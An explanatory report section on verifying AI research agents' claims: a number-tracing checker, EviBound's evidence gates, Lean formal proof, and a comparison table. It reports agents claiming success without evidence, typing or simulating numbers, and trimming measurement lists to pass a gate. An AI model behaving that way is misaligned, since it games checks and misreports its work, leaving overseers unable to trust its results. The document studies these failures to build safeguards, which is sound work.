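Newer models raise few false alarms when they look only for mismatches between a paper and its code. *Dude* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found 64% of the known mismatches in the SciCoQA data set, and that 94% of the mismatches it reported were real. A system of several cooperating agents, also running on GPT-5.5, found 83%, and 96% of its reports were real.

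AI judges that read the files can still disagree, as two did on 8 of 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*. They may also check only a few headline numbers, whereas a simple program can check all of them.

### Tracing each number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a claim-to-evidence checker for this. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. It first extracts the numbers from a paper, with the surrounding words or table labels. Then it collects every number in the agent's result files and logs. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because an agent can type a number there without running anything.

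The checker takes each number in the paper through three steps:

1. **Match the value.** It looks for entries in the files that round to the reported number. A paper that says 0.8749 matches a file entry of 0.87487.
2. **Score the context.** It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry in the file.
3. **Test nearby false values.** It repeats the first two steps with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. The real number has to score higher than all of them.

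The context score is:

score = shared words / √(words in either × words in the paper's context)

Suppose the paper's context has ten distinct words, the file's label has five, and three appear in both. Together they have 12 distinct words, so the score is 3/√(12 × 10), or about 0.27. The checker certifies a number only if the score is at least 0.12. Certifying a number means confirming that it came from the result the paper describes.

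One paper reported that "half-chain entropy", a quantity from quantum physics, rises to 0.8749 bits. The best match in the files was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38. None of the false values scored as high, so the checker certified the number.

Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result. Human annotators agreed with the checker in both cases. The second case was close, though, and a slightly more helpful label could have raised the wrong number's score above the threshold.

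Searching the files for a number, with no other check, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most were real values from the wrong experiment. The context score catches many of these. The false values guard against coincidental matches. With them, the checker certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong numbers, down from 18.9%.

Annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). But the checker certified only about a third of the numbers that a person could trace. In a paper with 100 numbers, 75 of them traceable, it would certify about 25. About 50 of the numbers it didn't certify would also be traceable.

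A number marked "not verified" may therefore still be correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed in one sample. For 13, it found the right entry but the match scored slightly too low, often because the sentence contained several numbers. For six, nearby false values matched equally well, and for the other 18, a different entry scored higher. An unverified number is a reason for someone to check the files, but it usually shouldn't be treated as evidence of misconduct.

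The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same passages and the three best matches for each number. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The checker accepted seven of all 53 unsupported numbers. The two methods both accepted 52 of the numbers set aside for comparing them, and 51 of those were traceable. It makes sense to use them together and have a person read the cases where they disagree.

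Even a certified number can come from a bad experiment, or from simulated scores that the agent saved in a results file.

### Gates that block unsupported claims

A harness can also block a claim from the paper until the agent supplies evidence for it. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with two such checks.

Before the experiment, the first gate requires the agent to list the files and measurements that would prove the task was complete. Three reviewing agents must approve the list, and the gate rejects vague requirements and placeholders such as "TBD". After the experiment, the second gate uses MLflow, a program that keeps records of experiments, to check that the run exists and finished, that the promised files are there and, if the list calls for it, that the measurements fall within a stated range.

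Chen tested the idea on eight small tasks, running each once with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| System | Outcome on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Instructions to check its own work, no gates | Claimed success on all eight, with evidence for none |
| Second gate only | Two counted as false claims |
| Both gates | Seven verified, one blocked |

The test is too small to establish an error rate. The first row also exaggerates the problem, because that system didn't have to keep records and could have completed a task and still had no evidence. An agent may keep a record in one run and not in the next, so one run per task may not be enough, though Chen argues that it is because a record either exists or doesn't.

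In both failures in the second row, the second gate blocked the false claims, according to Chen's own case studies. The first gate added an earlier warning, before the agent had spent time on the experiment. But the task it blocked was one that the system with only the second gate had completed.

An agent can also pass a gate by planning fewer measurements. In one task, the first gate rejected a list of eight measurements because the code didn't produce three of them. The system cut the list to five and passed. That is reasonable if the three didn't matter, but an agent could drop an inconvenient measurement in the same way. Passing the gates also doesn't show that a finished run tested the right question.

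### Formal proof

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved, so an invented result or a missing step makes the check fail.

A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI in November 2026, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. It was 17 million lines long, far too much for a human referee. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,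 after several independent checks.

Nobody had to trust Claude's account of its own work, because the proof was the evidence. Chen suggests that theoretical research could use formal proofs as the evidence a gate requires. Machine-learning experiments have no equivalent, because Lean could prove that a training program follows its specification, but not that the test images resemble the ones people will use the model on.

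People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper says it means, because a paper can exaggerate what a correct theorem shows. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, but that statement is uninformative because there are no such primes. Reading a theorem and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof.

Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new, so it would have accepted the correct AI solutions to Erdős problems that people had already solved. It doesn't check whether a theorem is important either. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, so in that case the AI system didn't have to decide what was worth proving.

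### The checks compared

The table shows what each check can do about the four failures. It also includes the literature searches that systems use to test whether an idea is new.

| Check | Overclaiming and fabrication | Missed prior work | Faulty experiment code | Weak findings treated as important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper alone | Finds contradictions in the text | Finds some misused citations | Rarely finds it | Can raise doubts, but judges importance poorly |
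| Checking the plan | Comes before there are results | Little use without a search | Finds many design flaws before the code runs | Could help, but untested |
| Reading the paper with code and logs | Finds many hidden failures and selected results | Can show that a search was shallow | Finds the most, with some false alarms | Can show that the evidence is thin |
| Tracing numbers | Finds misattributed numbers, not broad conclusions | No | No, if faulty code saved the number | No |
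| Evidence gates | Block claims with no record behind them | No | Block unfinished runs | No |
| Formal proof | Rules out false theorems, not exaggerated descriptions | No | Applies to proofs, not experiments | No |
| Searching the literature | Can expose false claims of novelty | Finds some of it, but an empty search proves little | No | Can show that a result was already known |
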